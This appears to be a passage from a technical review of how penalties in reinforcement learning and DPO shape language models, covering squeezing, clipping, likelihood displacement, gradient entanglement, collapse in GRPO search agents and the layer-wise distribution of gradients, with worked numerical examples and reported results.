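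Response length may also contribute. Zhu and colleagues' loss divides each response's contribution by its length T. The average gradients of reward-only and penalty-only training therefore differ by the gradient of the mean of 1/T, which gives reward-only training an additional push toward short responses.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found a difference in this direction in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their model wrote shorter and shorter responses when it learned only from correct ones, and longer responses when it learned only from wrong ones. They attribute this to rewards favoring the most efficient route to a right answer. Both explanations fit the result.

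### Concentration by rank

To see where the probability went, Peng and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens at each position in a response by probability and tracked each rank's average log-probability through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems, using GRPO, rewards alone, or penalties alone.

Under GRPO, the top-ranked token's probability moved toward 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average log-probability fell below −8 (a probability of about 0.0003) for the second-ranked token and below −10 for the third. Training with rewards alone strengthened this concentration, while training with penalties alone slowed it but did not stop it. Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining concentration to squeezing. The exact policy gradient also predicts it when one correct continuation starts out more likely than another.

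These averages give great weight to positions where the model is almost certain of the next token, so they could fall a long way even if the model kept real alternatives at the few positions where a solution can branch. The same models' Pass@256 suggests this happened to some extent. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average Pass@256 over six mathematics benchmarks was 76.4% before training, 76.1% after GRPO and 80.3% after training with penalties alone. For the Llama model, the figures were 68.9%, 69.5% and 69.7%.

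Training with penalties alone gave a lower Pass@1 than GRPO in both models, at 39.5% against 41.7% for Qwen and 22.5% against 23.3% for Llama. Peng and colleagues describe this as a drawback of training only on negative samples, though both models still scored higher than before training, when Qwen was at 25.8% and Llama at 14.2%.

Their method, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), changes both kinds of update at positions with high entropy. When a response is correct, CaSP shifts a small part of the reward from the sampled token to the three most likely tokens. When a response is wrong, CaSP strengthens the penalty by about 10%, but only if the sampled token was the most likely one, to avoid adding to the squeezing.

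CaSP reached 43.4% on Pass@1 and 80.5% on Pass@256 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its advantage over penalties alone is almost entirely in single-attempt accuracy. Pass@1 dropped by 9.3 percentage points when Peng and colleagues applied the method to every token instead of only at uncertain positions. Because CaSP also changes the rewards, these results do not directly test stronger top-token penalties.

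In a small decision problem, a policy makes three choices in a row, and six sequences of choices earn a reward. GRPO settled on one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus recovered all six but lowered accuracy to 48%, because the bonus also moved probability to useless actions. CaSP kept all six and reached 100% accuracy.

### Separating the four kinds of update

A wrong response contains likely and unlikely tokens, and penalties affect them differently. YSS and colleagues separated these effects by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems and keeping only one kind of token update throughout each run. The table shows the outcomes.

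| Tokens updated | Entropy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peak tokens | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Rewarded valley tokens | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Penalized peak tokens | Rose | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Penalized valley tokens | Fell | Improved at first, then collapsed into repetitive or generic text |

The changes in entropy match the one-step predictions. They also show that penalties can ruin a model in two opposite ways.

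In a second model, Qwen3-4B, entropy changed in the same directions, but penalties on valley tokens did not cause an immediate collapse. YSS and colleagues suggest that the model's lower entropy may have protected it. A model that is usually confident samples few valley tokens, so it receives few of these penalties.

SmolLM3-3B learned quickly but later collapsed when it was trained with all of the penalties and none of the rewards. Training with all of the rewards and none of the penalties worked about as well as the baseline, DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These results led to Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), which updates the model only on responses that score above their group's average.

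In a simplified analysis with rewards of 0 and 1, a correct response has an advantage of 1 − q, where q is the share of correct responses. The average update is then (1 − q) times the ordinary policy gradient, so training slows on problems the model already solves almost every time. In the two-output example, the probability of the wrong answer would fall only as 1/(2√t).

WAPO did best on questions that required several searches. On the hardest of these benchmarks, Qwen3-4B reached 37.4% with WAPO, compared with 27.6% with the next best method. DAPO collapsed in four of six runs on such tasks. On the mathematics problems, however, the same model reached 62.0% with WAPO and 64.8% with GRPO. Removing penalties made training more stable, but in some settings also removed a useful signal.

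### What clipping limits and what it misses

PPO and GRPO use clipping to keep a model close to the version that produced the current batch. Let r be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and ε a constant, often 0.2. The objective for one token is

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces values outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. A token has no gradient when the minimum selects the clipped term and r lies outside the interval.

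| Advantage | r below 1 − ε | r inside the interval | r above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Active | Active | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Active | Active |

Suppose r = 5 and ε = 0.2. With A = +1, the two terms are 5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which is constant, so the update stops. With A = −1, the terms are −5 and −1.2. The minimum is −5, so the penalty stays active and is five times as strong as at the first update.

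*When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this asymmetry as a source of very large gradients. A penalized token can have a high ratio if other updates on the same batch have raised its probability, which may happen when a correct response contains the same token in a similar context. The ratio can become enormous if the token was extremely unlikely when sampled. A rise in its probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ makes the penalty 1,000 times as strong as usual.

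The penalty on the token's own logit is proportional to r(1 − p), which can reach 1/(4p₀), where p₀ is the token's probability at sampling. For a token sampled at probability 10⁻⁶, the limit is 250,000. The update is corrective in that it pushes down a token that has become more likely, but the same factor multiplies the upward pushes on all the other logits, and therefore the squeezing. Many training programs cap the size of the total gradient, and some also cap r for negative advantages.

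At the first update on a new batch, r equals 1, so this problem requires several updates on the same batch. Miao and colleagues compared runs that used each response once with runs that reused responses, across six Qwen and Llama models and four kinds of tasks. Reuse sped up early learning but led to severe declines in performance that did not occur in the runs without reuse. This fits their explanation, although reuse also changes the model in other ways.

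The lower clipping limit doesn't bound how far a token's probability can fall over a run. With ε = 0.2, the penalty on a token stops once its probability has dropped by 20%, but the next batch starts from the new probability. A token that is sampled and penalized in every batch could become a thousand times less likely in 31 batches. Clipping also removes only the token's own gradient, so updates on other tokens may lower its probability further.

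Tighter clipping does not always help. YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B with two lower limits, and the run with the tighter limit collapsed as entropy rose. The ratio varies most for unlikely tokens, so clipping removes a large part of the penalties on valley tokens. Those penalties lower entropy, so removing them leaves less to offset the penalties on likely tokens, which raise it. In their standard GRPO runs, YSS and colleagues set ε to 9, which makes the lower limit negative, so it never stops a penalty.

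Clipping may also explain some of the difference between rewards and penalties in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, who used ε = 0.2 and several updates per batch. Among rewarded tokens, clipping mainly removes updates on unlikely tokens, which would have raised entropy, while among penalized tokens it mainly removes updates that would have lowered entropy. Both effects would increase the difference, but Zhu and colleagues did not test how much clipping contributed.

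### Do penalties preserve or destroy diversity?

Zhu and colleagues see penalties as a way to preserve diversity, but *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes them as part of a self-reinforcing loss of diversity. In that account, rewards suppress solutions that the model did not sample, and penalties then return probability to the dominant tokens. Once a valid alternative becomes rare, the model no longer samples it, so training cannot reward it.

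The last step of this argument depends on the same factor of p(s) that makes on-policy penalties fade, and this factor also makes recovery slow. In the two-output example, an output whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001 takes 506 units of time to climb back if training rewards it whenever the model samples it, which is as long as the fall took. Practical runs are short, so such a loss may still be permanent in effect.

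The paper's measurements do not show a collapse from stronger penalties. It compares GRPO with a baseline modeled on Zhu and colleagues' method, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average coverage, measured as Pass@256 on three benchmarks and Pass@16 on two, was 77.4% for the baseline, 76.6% for GRPO and 77.0% for the untrained model. The differences are small and slightly favor the baseline, which puts more emphasis on penalties.

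Distinguishing likely from unlikely tokens resolves much of the conflict. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of selected tokens by 5 or 0.2 during otherwise normal training. Strengthening penalties on high-probability tokens raised entropy, and strengthening them on low-probability tokens lowered it. Runs by YSS and colleagues show the same pattern in other models.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful diversity. Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in the responses had not appeared earlier in training. Penalties alone produced the most new sequences, which they interpret as the model discovering new reasoning paths. But garbled text contains new sequences too, so a higher count is weak evidence of better reasoning unless the model also solves more problems.

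The source of the penalized text explains the sharpest contrast. The DPO runs repeatedly penalized the same rejected responses, many of them unlikely, which favors squeezing. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the model was penalized less often as it made fewer errors. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the text's source.

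The effect of penalties also depends on training length. Zhu and colleagues found early gains followed by a decline, as did YSS and colleagues. Penalties may therefore look safe in a short run, even if a longer run of the same method would end in collapse. Fading should make long on-policy runs gentler, but it applies to outputs that occur mainly in wrong responses. Tokens that also appear in correct responses remain common, and the model keeps receiving penalties on them as long as it makes any mistakes.

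These three factors don't explain every result. Tang and colleagues trained three models with penalties alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved, though less than with rewards and penalties together, and its Pass@32 was similar to DAPO's. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned reasoning from a stronger model's outputs, got worse. All three runs were on-policy and penalized the model's own errors, so the starting model must also matter. The clearest successes of penalty-only training come from Qwen models, and Zhu and colleagues list their focus on these models as a limitation.

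The initial success rate may be one reason. If a model fails almost every time, nearly all its responses receive the same penalty. The average gradient is then close to zero, and random differences between samples dominate the updates. GRPO skips groups in which every response is wrong, but the penalty-only method of Zhu and colleagues does not.

A result from Peng and colleagues fits this explanation. On a set of logic puzzles, a general-purpose 7B Qwen model started with a Pass@1 of 3.1%. GRPO raised this to 34.0%, while Weighted-REINFORCE lowered it to 0.8%. They take this as evidence that negative samples alone are insufficient, although Weighted-REINFORCE also includes small rewards for correct responses. At a success rate of 3.1%, Weighted-REINFORCE puts about 300 times as much total weight on wrong responses as on correct ones. At 63.2%, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started on MATH, the ratio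 is only about six.

A low success rate would not explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became worse. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the starting model and problem difficulty separately, and continue each run well past the point where accuracy first levels off.

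## How a penalty on one response moves other responses

A network uses the same weights to compute its logits for every text, so a penalty in one context also changes probabilities in others. The penalty can lower the probability of responses that were never penalized in training, and even of responses that were rewarded.

### Three factors in the change

Ren and Sutherland give a formula for how one training step affects another example. Let u be the context where training makes the update and o the context that we observe. For a single next token, and to first order in the step size η on the weights, the change in the log-probabilities at o is

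Δ log p(o) = −η · N(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

- G(u) is the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u. For a penalty, −G(u) gives the familiar pushes, down on the penalized token and up on all the others.
- K(o, u) is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how similar the two contexts are to the network. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one for a logit at o and one for a logit at u. The kernel converts a push on the logits at u into a movement of the logits at o.
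- N(o) depends only on the current distribution at o. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities at o.

With free logits, K is the identity matrix when o and u are the same context and zero when they differ, which gives the earlier one-step formula.

Suppose training penalizes the answer Melbourne, which has probability 0.10, at a prompt asking for the capital of Australia. At a second prompt, "The capital of the state of Victoria is", the model gives 0.80 to Melbourne, 0.10 to Sydney and 0.05 each to Canberra and Perth. If only the output head learns, K is the dot product of the two prompts' final hidden states times the identity matrix. If that dot product is half the squared length of the hidden state at the first prompt, every logit at the second prompt moves half as far as at the first. Melbourne, the correct answer for Victoria, then loses 0.102 of probability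 per unit of logit step, while Sydney gains 0.062. Melbourne's loss is almost as large as the 0.124 it loses at the prompt where training penalized it.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of a 4 and for similar-looking images of a 9. Predictions for images that look very different hardly change. These effects accumulate over many steps, so the trained network gives noticeably more probability to "9" on images of a 4 than to most other wrong digits. The same pattern appears with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. A penalty reverses the sign of the update, so lowering the probability of "4" on one image would also lower it on similar images of a 9.

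The formula holds for one small step. To apply it to a training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, since the kernel may grow or shrink as long as similar examples remain the most affected. They checked this on the digits and on language models. The assumption would fail if training made two previously unrelated contexts similar.

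For a response with many tokens, the formula sums over all the tokens that training updates, and the kernel depends on the text before each of them. DPO has two such sums with opposite signs, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected one. Ren argues in his thesis that a preferred response's own update pushes it up strongly, while the rejected response paired with it pushes it down locally. The rejected responses to all the other prompts each push it down slightly, and thousands of these small pushes can outweigh the upward one.

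### When the preferred response becomes less likely

By 2024, several groups had found that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses. Early work attributed this to limited model capacity, interactions among many training examples, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and showed that it can occur without any of these factors.

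In one experiment, three models were trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected responses were one token each. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
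|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good responses, as in the last row, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. Displacement also occurred in models trained without the supervised phase.

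Squeezing on free logits cannot produce these results, because it cancels when training rewards one token and penalizes another in the same context. If the final hidden state stays fixed, the log-probability of the preferred token y⁺ rises in proportion to 1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻), where y⁻ is the rejected token. This quantity is never negative, so the preferred token can become less likely only if the hidden state changes.

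Razin and colleagues analyze a model in which both the output head and the hidden states can change freely. A DPO step moves the hidden state along W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), the preferred token's row in the output head minus the dispreferred token's row. This changes the logit of any other token z in proportion to the dot product of W(z) with that difference.

A two-dimensional example shows how an opposite answer can gain probability. Suppose the output head's row for "No" is (−1, 2), for "Never" (−2, 2) and for "Yes" (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), because their shared second coordinate cancels. Moving the hidden state one unit in this direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO intends, but "Yes" gains the most. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.3 for "Yes", the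 log-probability of "No" initially falls at a rate of 0.8 per unit step and that of "Yes" rises at 2.2. The simultaneous update to the output head raises "No", so displacement occurs only when the hidden state's movement has the larger effect.

### The CHES score

Longer responses add a second route. The model predicts each token from a different hidden state, and an update to the output head at one position affects other positions in proportion to the dot product of their hidden states. Razin and colleagues summarize this influence in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the final hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

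CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Suppose the preferred response is a refusal with H⁺ = (3, 1). If the rejected response is another refusal with H⁻ = (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected response complies with the request and has H⁻ = (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

CHES simplifies the exact expression, which also weights each pair of positions by how similar the model's prediction errors are at those positions. These weights lie between −2 and 2, and CHES sets them all to 1 because most were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. The score also depends on length. If the compliant response were twice as long, with H⁻ = (2, 6), its score would rise from −4 to 2. A normalized version corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second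 by the square of the preferred response's length.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the examples in two public preference datasets and trained separate models on groups of 512 examples from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order. In the lowest-scoring groups, preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the outcome.

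### Training toward refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to rank two responses of the same type. Because both models already refused often, over 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

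The training was meant to raise refusal rates but lowered them. On the training requests, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out requests. Penalizing one refusal had made other refusals less likely too, including the preferred ones. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant responses, though such pairs explicitly reward compliance.

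The models had written these responses themselves, so displacement does not require the unlikely, off-policy text that causes the strongest squeezing.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also raised refusal rates, but by less. The benefit of filtering disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so the method has to discard most of the data to work.

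### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem with fewer assumptions about the network. DPO rewards a wider margin between two log-probabilities without specifying how either should change. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. For a small step of strength c,

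Δ log p(y⁺) ≈ c · (|g⁺|² − g⁺ · g⁻),

Δ log p(y⁻) ≈ c · (g⁺ · g⁻ − |g⁻|²).

The margin grows by c · |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative. Three outcomes are possible.

| Size of g⁺ · g⁻ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both \|g⁺\|² and \|g⁻\|² | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with \|g⁺\|² smaller | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with \|g⁻\|² smaller | Rises further | Rises |

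If |g⁺|² = 4, |g⁻|² = 9 and g⁺ · g⁻ = 5, the preferred log-probability changes by −c and the rejected one by −4c. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which explains why both probabilities tend to fall. The case in the last row is a separate danger for safety training, because a response that training is meant to suppress becomes more likely.

The dot product g⁺ · g⁻ combines the kernel between the two responses with their error signals, so entanglement is the three-factor formula applied to a single pair. It gives the direction of change for both responses, but not which other responses gain probability.

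Yuan and colleagues also examined where the preferred response loses probability, using two responses that differ in one token in the middle. Before that token, the responses are identical, so the reward and penalty cancel. At that token, the preferred response gains probability. After it, training rewards and penalizes the same words in slightly different contexts. If the model gives those words a higher probability after the preferred token, as Yuan and colleagues assume, the preferred response loses probability on them.

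In a test with GPT-2 small, the preferred answer became more likely when the pair was "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer can become less likely even when answers are one token long, so the increase in this test may depend on the two words used. They also found that edit distance predicts little, so the decrease with longer answers applies only to nearly identical pairs.

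The formulas suggest scaling the two gradients to equal length as a remedy. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by c · |g⁺| · (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the gradients, and this can't be negative. The guarantee covers only the pair in the current update. Training can also restrict the update to the tokens that distinguish the two responses. Yuan and colleagues also compared existing methods on a summarization dataset, where four methods that add a direct reward for the preferred response raised its log-probability, while DPO lowered it.

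### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

Work on displacement then moved from DPO to reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form in GRPO, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. Correct responses become less likely or only slightly more likely, even though training rewards them.

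Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses per mathematics question, kept questions with both right and wrong responses, and applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model for each question. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct responses became less likely on a significant share of the questions. Without the penalties on wrong responses, the likelihood of correct responses gained several times as much on many of the worst-affected questions. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it gained less on some questions without penalties. Qwen's average score after full training was also lower without penalties (39.8%) than with GRPO (41.1%).

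The affected questions tended to have wrong responses that were almost right. In one example, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but omits 29 from the final set and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in this response, including the correct steps that also appear in right responses.

Deng and colleagues estimate the harm from each penalized token by comparing it with every token in the correct responses. For each pair, they multiply the similarity of the prediction errors by the dot product of the hidden states, then sum the products. In the primes example, high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". A related score for whole questions identified 60% of the ten most affected questions for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 21% for a random ranking.

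The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), weakens the penalty on tokens whose total exceeds a threshold. In the one-step test, removing these penalties increased the gain of correct responses more than removing the same number of random penalties. In full training, NTHR raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over GRPO in five comparisons. This is weaker evidence because the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, comes mainly from five more correct answers on one set of 40 competition problems. The model's scores on two larger sets fell.

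### Collapse in search agents

The problem is more severe for models that use tools over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. With ordinary GRPO, all four versions collapsed within 300 steps.

In the run described in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses first stayed level while rewards rose. It declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, with rewards still rising, and then dropped sharply as the gradients became very large. When single updates from this last phase were tested, they lowered the probability of correct responses on more than half of the questions.

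Deng and colleagues trace the decline to penalties on good searches in wrong responses. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalized these searches because the final answer was wrong. Search results also put unfamiliar text into the context, which makes the model less confident in what it writes next. Unlikely tokens have larger error signals, so penalizing them has more effect on similar correct responses. More responses then become unlikely, which strengthens the next round of penalties.

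Their remedy adds a loss term whenever a search or answer in a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely than before the update. The term applies only to the tokens that lost probability. A weak version delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a version 20 times as strong prevented it. For the 7B base model, the average score on seven question sets rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The lower score is from the best ordinary GRPO checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain comes from training longer. The remedy's success supports displacement as a cause of the collapse, but the added term also keeps the model close to its previous version, which could stabilize training for other reasons.

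### Where these explanations differ from squeezing

All of these accounts start from the same softmax gradient, and some papers treat the effects as the same. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. They attribute the fall in the probability of preferred responses to errors that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves steeply. To counter this, they compute each gradient after slightly perturbing the output layer, which improved DPO in three models.

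The two effects differ, though, in which outputs gain probability. In squeezing, the output that was already the most likely gains, regardless of its meaning. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the gain also depends on the direction of each token's row in the output head, so an unlikely token such as "Yes" can overtake a likely one.

In longer responses, paired rewards and penalties no longer cancel the squeezing completely. Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens and fixed random hidden states, in which each token depends only on the previous one. He trained it on random sequences, rewarding some and penalizing others of equal length. The predictions became more concentrated, whereas training with rewards alone made them flatter. Because the hidden states were fixed, the output head was enough to cause the concentration. In DPO runs on language models, Ren found that the most likely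 tokens gained probability even when the context was random text that had never appeared in training. This supports a widespread squeezing effect in addition to the local effects of similar responses.

Entropy also distinguishes the explanations. Squeezing lowers entropy, but in the search agents it rose sharply before the collapse. Many of the penalized tokens belonged to correct searches that were initially likely under the model, and penalizing likely tokens tends to raise entropy. Displacement can therefore accompany a collapse whether entropy rises or falls.

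### Which unpenalized behaviors change

If a penalty changes only the output head, its effect on the same token in another context depends on the dot product of the two hidden states. The penalty lowers the token's logit there if the product is positive and raises it if the product is negative. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of the products between preferred and rejected responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so the penalty usually lowers the logit. A model penalized for refusing a harmless medical question may also refuse dangerous ones less often if its hidden states for the two kinds of question are similar. Outputs that gained probability in the first context, such as the opening words of a helpful answer, tend to gain it in the second as well.

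A behavior can therefore disappear without being penalized itself because it shares features with a penalized one. Its disappearance does not show that the shared features have changed, since an update to the output head alone can suppress both behaviors and leave those features intact. In the one-token experiments, however, the preferred token could not have lost probability if the final hidden state had stayed fixed, so training must have changed the layers before the output head. The hidden state could have shifted only slightly, along the difference between two rows of the output head, which would leave most of its other properties decodable.

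## Which layers receive the gradient

If negative gradients concentrated in the last layers, a penalty could suppress an output while leaving most of the computation that produces it unchanged. Whether they concentrate there depends on how the error signal travels back from the logits and how the optimizer turns gradients into weight changes.

### The gradient in the head and in earlier matrices

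Let E be the error signal for one sampled token a, meaning the gradient of the training objective with respect to the logits. Its entries are the familiar pushes,

E(v) = rA · (1[v = a] − p(v)),

where A is the advantage and r the probability ratio used in PPO and GRPO. The output head computes the logits as z = Wh. The weight in row v and column k of W multiplies h(k) and affects only the logit of v, so its gradient is E(v) · h(k). For the whole matrix this gives

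G(head) = E hᵀ.

Now take any earlier weight matrix M, with input x and output y = Mx. A change in y affects the logits through all the later layers. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to y, the chain rule gives

G(M) = (Jᵀ E) xᵀ.

Miao and colleagues derive the gradient for both the head and an earlier matrix. The head receives the error signal directly, while the earlier matrix receives it after it has passed back through the head and any layers in between.

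The entries of E sum to zero, so the signal returned to the earlier layers depends only on differences between the tokens' rows of W. When training penalizes Melbourne in the Australian example, it pushes the final hidden state along 0.60 times Sydney's row, plus 0.25 times Canberra's and 0.05 times Perth's, minus 0.90 times Melbourne's. Anything the four rows have in common cancels, so the more similar the rows are, the weaker this signal is. The head receives the full signal however similar they are.

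The sum of a gradient matrix's squared entries is often called its energy. This equals |E|² · |h|² for the head's gradient and |JᵀE|² · |x|² for an earlier matrix's gradient. In a small step of plain gradient descent, the update to each weight matrix lowers the penalized token's log-probability in proportion to the energy of that matrix's gradient, so a matrix's share of the total energy is also its share of the decrease.

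The advantage multiplies every layer's gradient by the same factor. Reversing its sign reverses these gradients but leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so penalizing a token distributes the gradient across layers in the same proportions as rewarding that token in the same context. If penalties concentrate the gradient in certain layers more than rewards do, the cause must be which tokens training penalizes and how strongly.

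### The part of the signal that trains only the head

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so moving h cannot produce every pattern of logit changes. Multiplying E by Wᵀ removes the patterns that h cannot produce. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the removed part in five families of pretrained models on 10,000 web documents and found that its length was 95 to 99% of the full signal's.

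The surviving and lost parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part has about 14 to 31% of the full length. This agrees with the cosine similarities Godey and Artzi report, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3. These measurements come from ordinary next-token prediction. The error signal in reinforcement learning has the same form but comes from tokens the model sampled itself, so the shares may differ.

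Godey and Artzi describe the removed part as destroyed and argue that the loss slows training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that the removed part still trains the head, since it remains in E hᵀ. In a very small language model with a hidden width of 32, removing this part from the head's updates raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Halving the number of directions in the signal to the earlier layers raised it by only 0.06. These models were trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about a penalty on a finished language model. The algebra still applies there, so for a single token, an update to the head can reproduce the softmax pushes exactly, while the earlier layers can only approximate them.

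### A bound on the gradient of earlier matrices

Miao and colleagues prove that, for any earlier matrix M,

|G(M)|² / |G(head)|² ≤ S / (1 − p(a))², with S = 4βC/α.

The constants α and β bound the squared lengths, per hidden dimension, of the vectors entering the matrices. The value for h is at least α, and the value for x is at most β. Both bounds hold mainly because a pre-norm transformer normalizes the input to each attention and feed-forward part. The constant C limits how strongly the logits react to a change in y. It is an upper bound on both the squared length of the sampled token's row of J and the probability-weighted average of the squared lengths of all rows. Miao and colleagues assume that such a bound exists and support the assumption with measurements.

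The sampled token's entry in E has size |rA| · (1 − p(a)), so |E|² is at least (rA)²(1 − p(a))². The signal that returns to M is rA times the difference between the sampled token's row of J and the average row. The squared length of that difference is at most 4C, so the squared length of the signal is at most 4C(rA)². Dividing this upper bound by the lower bound on |E|² cancels r and A, leaving 4C/(1 − p(a))².

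Across ten models with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, the median of S was at most about 0.06, and its 95th percentile was at most 0.37. Guaranteeing the bound for every token would require worst-case values of S, so with these estimates it describes only typical tokens.

The bound is tightest for unlikely tokens and becomes useless for tokens the model is almost certain of. This is largely a result of the proof. It lets the head's signal shrink as p(a) approaches 1 but not the signal to M, although both shrink. The average row includes the sampled token's own row with weight p(a), so the difference between the two equals 1 − p(a) times the difference from the average of the other rows. Keeping this factor gives a better bound from the same assumptions:

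|G(M)|² / |G(head)|² ≤ (S/2) · (1 + 1/(1 − p(a))).

The table compares the two for Llama-3.1-8B, where the median of S is 0.0149.

| Probability of the sampled token | Original bound | Bound with the factor kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 0.99 | 149 | 0.75 |

The bound shows that the head typically receives more gradient than any other single matrix, but not that it receives most of the gradient, because both versions compare the head with only one matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, or 224 in total. If each had 0.0149 times the head's energy, together they would have 3.3 times as much as the head. For an unlikely token and plain gradient descent, the head might then account for only 23% of the fall in log-probability. With the 95th percentile of S, which is 0.21 for this model, the figure could be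 as low as 2%. These are lower limits, and the head's real share may be much larger.

### The surge when training reuses samples

Miao and colleagues came to this bound by studying collapses in training that reused responses. They measured how far the weights moved every ten training steps, relative to their original size. As performance began to fall, the changes in the head's weights increased sharply, while those in the attention and feed-forward matrices stayed stable.

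No such surge appeared when training used each batch once. In two models, the head changed smoothly throughout training. A sudden concentration in the head is therefore part of a particular failure, and ordinary on-policy penalties need not produce it.

The bound only partly explains the surge. A very high ratio r multiplies a token's gradient in every layer, not only in the head. Miao and colleagues argue that unlikely tokens dominate the batch during a collapse and that the bound is tightest for them. The table shows that much of that tightness comes from the proof.

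In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the head's gradient spiked at the collapse, but the gradient norm of the whole network showed no distinct spike. If the head had supplied most of the total, the total should have spiked too, so the missing spike suggests that the other matrices together still supplied a large part of it.

They also built a safeguard that monitors the head's gradient and, when that gradient jumps, discards the current update and moves on to a new batch. This prevented the collapses and matched the single-use baseline's performance with up to 2.93 times fewer samples. Because the safeguard discards the gradient for all layers, its success shows that the head's gradient is a useful warning sign, but not that changes in the head cause the collapse.

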